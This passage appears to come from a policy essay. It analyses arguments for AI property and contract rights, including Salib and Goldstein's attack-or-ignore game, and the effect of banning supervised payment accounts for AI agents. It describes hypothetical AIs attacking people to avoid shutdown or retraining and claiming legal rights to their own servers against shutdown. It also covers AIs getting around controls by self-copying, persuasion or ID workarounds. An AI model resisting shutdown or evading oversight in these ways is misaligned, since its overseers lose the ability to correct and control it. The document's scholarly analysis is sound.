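*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by two of the same authors, goes further and argues that some future AIs should themselves have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for harm done to them. Companies already have these rights. The argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. It concerns "moderately powerful" systems, roughly as capable as people, that have different goals from ours and might win a conflict with us but couldn't be sure of it. Salib and Goldstein think today's AIs are too weak to qualify.

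The model is a game in which people and an AI can each attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to people and the second is the payoff to the AI.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
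|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI ignores people, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their exact sizes.

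A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough on its own. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would make AIs better off only by making people worse off.

Small contracts avoid both difficulties. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce that bargain as it would any other. In the model, each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3, and they can trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

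The argument also depends on property rights, because a contract is worthless to an AI if somebody can take the proceeds, as its owner can today. On this argument, the nightly transfer to Dana's account, which the first policy treats as a safeguard, would remove the AI's reason to keep trading peacefully.

### Does the game support the conclusion?

The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade years from now is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and write that discounting the future would generally just require more trades. That is true only for patient players. If each trade counts for δ times as much as the one before it, an endless series of trades is worth

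3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, this means discounting the future by less than about 20 percent a year. A less patient player would prefer to attack, however long the trading could continue. More frequent or more valuable trades would relax the condition, and the model's authors expect billions of agreements. But δ also has to cover the chance that the other side ends the arrangement, which could be large in a period of rapid change.

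The trading also can't have a known end. Once only 1,666 trades are left, they are worth 4,998 in total, which is less than attacking is worth. Each side can see that point coming and has a reason to strike before the other does. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation needs a game with no fixed number of rounds. That condition would fail if an AI expected to have no use for people by a particular year.

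They answer that people could remain useful long after AIs surpass them at every task. Their example is an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than any human, but that would take time away from finding primes, so it hires people. They admit that this isn't guaranteed, because AIs can copy themselves instead of hiring, and if energy were scarce, an AI might want the energy that keeps people alive for itself. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) states a similar doubt in its title.

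Even when trade would benefit both sides, each has to trust the other. With contracts, the game becomes a "stag hunt", in which each side does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting AIs rights early, while they are still weak, because giving up some control then would show that people meant to cooperate.

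*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar confrontation and also finds a peaceful outcome and a violent one, but peace is possible only if the AI expects seizing control to leave it worse off. If it expects to gain or break even, conflict is the only outcome. Property rights would therefore help keep the peace with such an AI only if they gave it enough that it would expect to be worse off after seizing control.

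### Could rights make an AI more dangerous?

An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein take this seriously but argue that rights would raise the risk only under three conditions:

1. The AI is moderately powerful when it gets the rights.
2. It can use them to become considerably more powerful.
3. It becomes so powerful that it neither fears a conflict nor gains anything from trade.

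To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI might have to get human approval before improving its own abilities, keep records of how it used computing power, and stay out of weapons and politics. An AI that broke these rules would lose money, which would not deter an AI without property.

They also claim that, in their model, rights can't make conflict more likely, because a moderately powerful AI without rights would almost certainly attack. Much of the case for rights depends on this assumption. If developers can keep such a system under control, or if it has no wish to attack, then granting it property adds a danger without removing one. Someone more optimistic about controlling AI should therefore find the case less convincing.

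*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* replies to Bengio and the others that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and feasible if AIs had rights. Human rights law already has ways of limiting one person's rights to protect other people. That answer is harder to combine with *Against Coercion* (2026), which would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need to exist. An agent would then have a legal claim to the server that somebody might need to shut down.

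In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi gives a reason for AIs to cooperate with people even if they don't need human workers. If AIs and people held property under the same law, taking everything from people would show that the law protected nobody, and each AI might then fear for its own property. In a 2026 podcast interview (AXRP's *48*), he contrasts this with Salib and Goldstein's argument, which relies on AIs wanting to employ humans. But human societies have often protected property for some groups and denied it to others, and AIs that could reliably distinguish AIs from people might do the same.

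### If the supervised account closes, where does the activity go?

Opponents of a ban expect it to drive agents into unsupervised wallets. Suppose 1,000 agents have supervised accounts and a regulator closes them all. If 900 go back to working through their owners' accounts and become harmless, while 100 move to self-custody wallets, the result depends on how dangerous those 100 are. If each is five times as dangerous as a supervised agent, the ban halves the total danger. If each is 20 times as dangerous, the ban doubles it. In general, a ban helps only if

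*d* × *k* < 1,

where *d* is the share of agents that move and *k* is how many times more dangerous they become. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of either number.

Older restrictions on payments have had mixed results. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) studied spam that advertised drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and software, and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 percent of these products. *Priceless* (McCoy et al., 2012) examined what happened when brand owners and card networks later began getting the sellers' accounts closed. Some sellers shut down, while others found new banks or got better at refusing investigators' test purchases. The closures did real damage to the trade, but they had to be kept up as sellers adapted.

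For years, many American cannabis shops sold legally under state law but had trouble getting bank accounts or card payments because the drug was illegal under federal law. They kept trading, mostly in cash, which was harder to trace and easier to steal.

The difference is probably due to the customers. Shoppers in a store can pay cash, while people buying pills from spam emails usually wanted to pay by card. Agents would probably divide in a similar way. The bakery won't buy crypto to pay for a logo, so an agent with such customers would lose sales if it lost its account. An agent that sells data to other programs could switch to x402 in an afternoon. That market was tiny in 2026, so it did not yet offer much business to agents that lost their accounts.

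Under a ban, Dana would have her customers pay her directly again, so her agent wouldn't end up unsupervised. The operators most likely to choose a self-custody wallet are those who don't want supervision, and many of them would have avoided Catena or Visa anyway. This equally weakens the claim that a ban would push ordinary agents out of supervision and the claim that supervised accounts would bring dangerous agents into it.

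An AI might also look for a workaround on its own, as Mona did when suppliers asked for digital ID. Salib and Goldstein expect a capable AI without rights to seek resources in other ways, such as persuading people to help it or copying itself across the internet. If they are right, closing accounts would be least effective against the most capable AIs, which are the ones people worry about most.

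### What officials have said about agents that get paid

The official positions in Clifford Chance's notes mostly concern agents as buyers, or the technology they pay with. The UK Treasury has signalled that new payments rules will cover payments by agents, and participants expected guidance from the FCA. The Bank of England had regarded open blockchains as incompatible with its requirements for central governance and final settlement, but participants thought it had moved towards asking whether the regulated company using a blockchain could meet those requirements. These are participants' accounts, not the regulators' statements, and the forthcoming rules may cover more than payments by agents.

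The roundtable had a session called "When software is the payer" but none on software as the payee. Participants suggested fitting agents into an existing UK category, the payment initiation service provider, which is a firm licensed to start payments from a customer's account with another provider. This could settle who is responsible when Dana's agent buys a typeface, but it wouldn't determine how much the agent may earn or keep. Participants also expected a certification scheme for agents, with uncertified ones left "at the margins" and few merchants willing to deal with them. Merchants can enforce such a scheme by refusing uncertified buyers, but an uncertified agent could still sell to customers who don't check.

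The notes come closest to discussing agents receiving money in a passage on trade between autonomous agents. If a blockchain records a payment between two wallets and neither belongs to a legal person, the law doesn't recognise the payment, and a court would find that nobody had received anything. The participants knew of such experiments on blockchains but had no legal solution.
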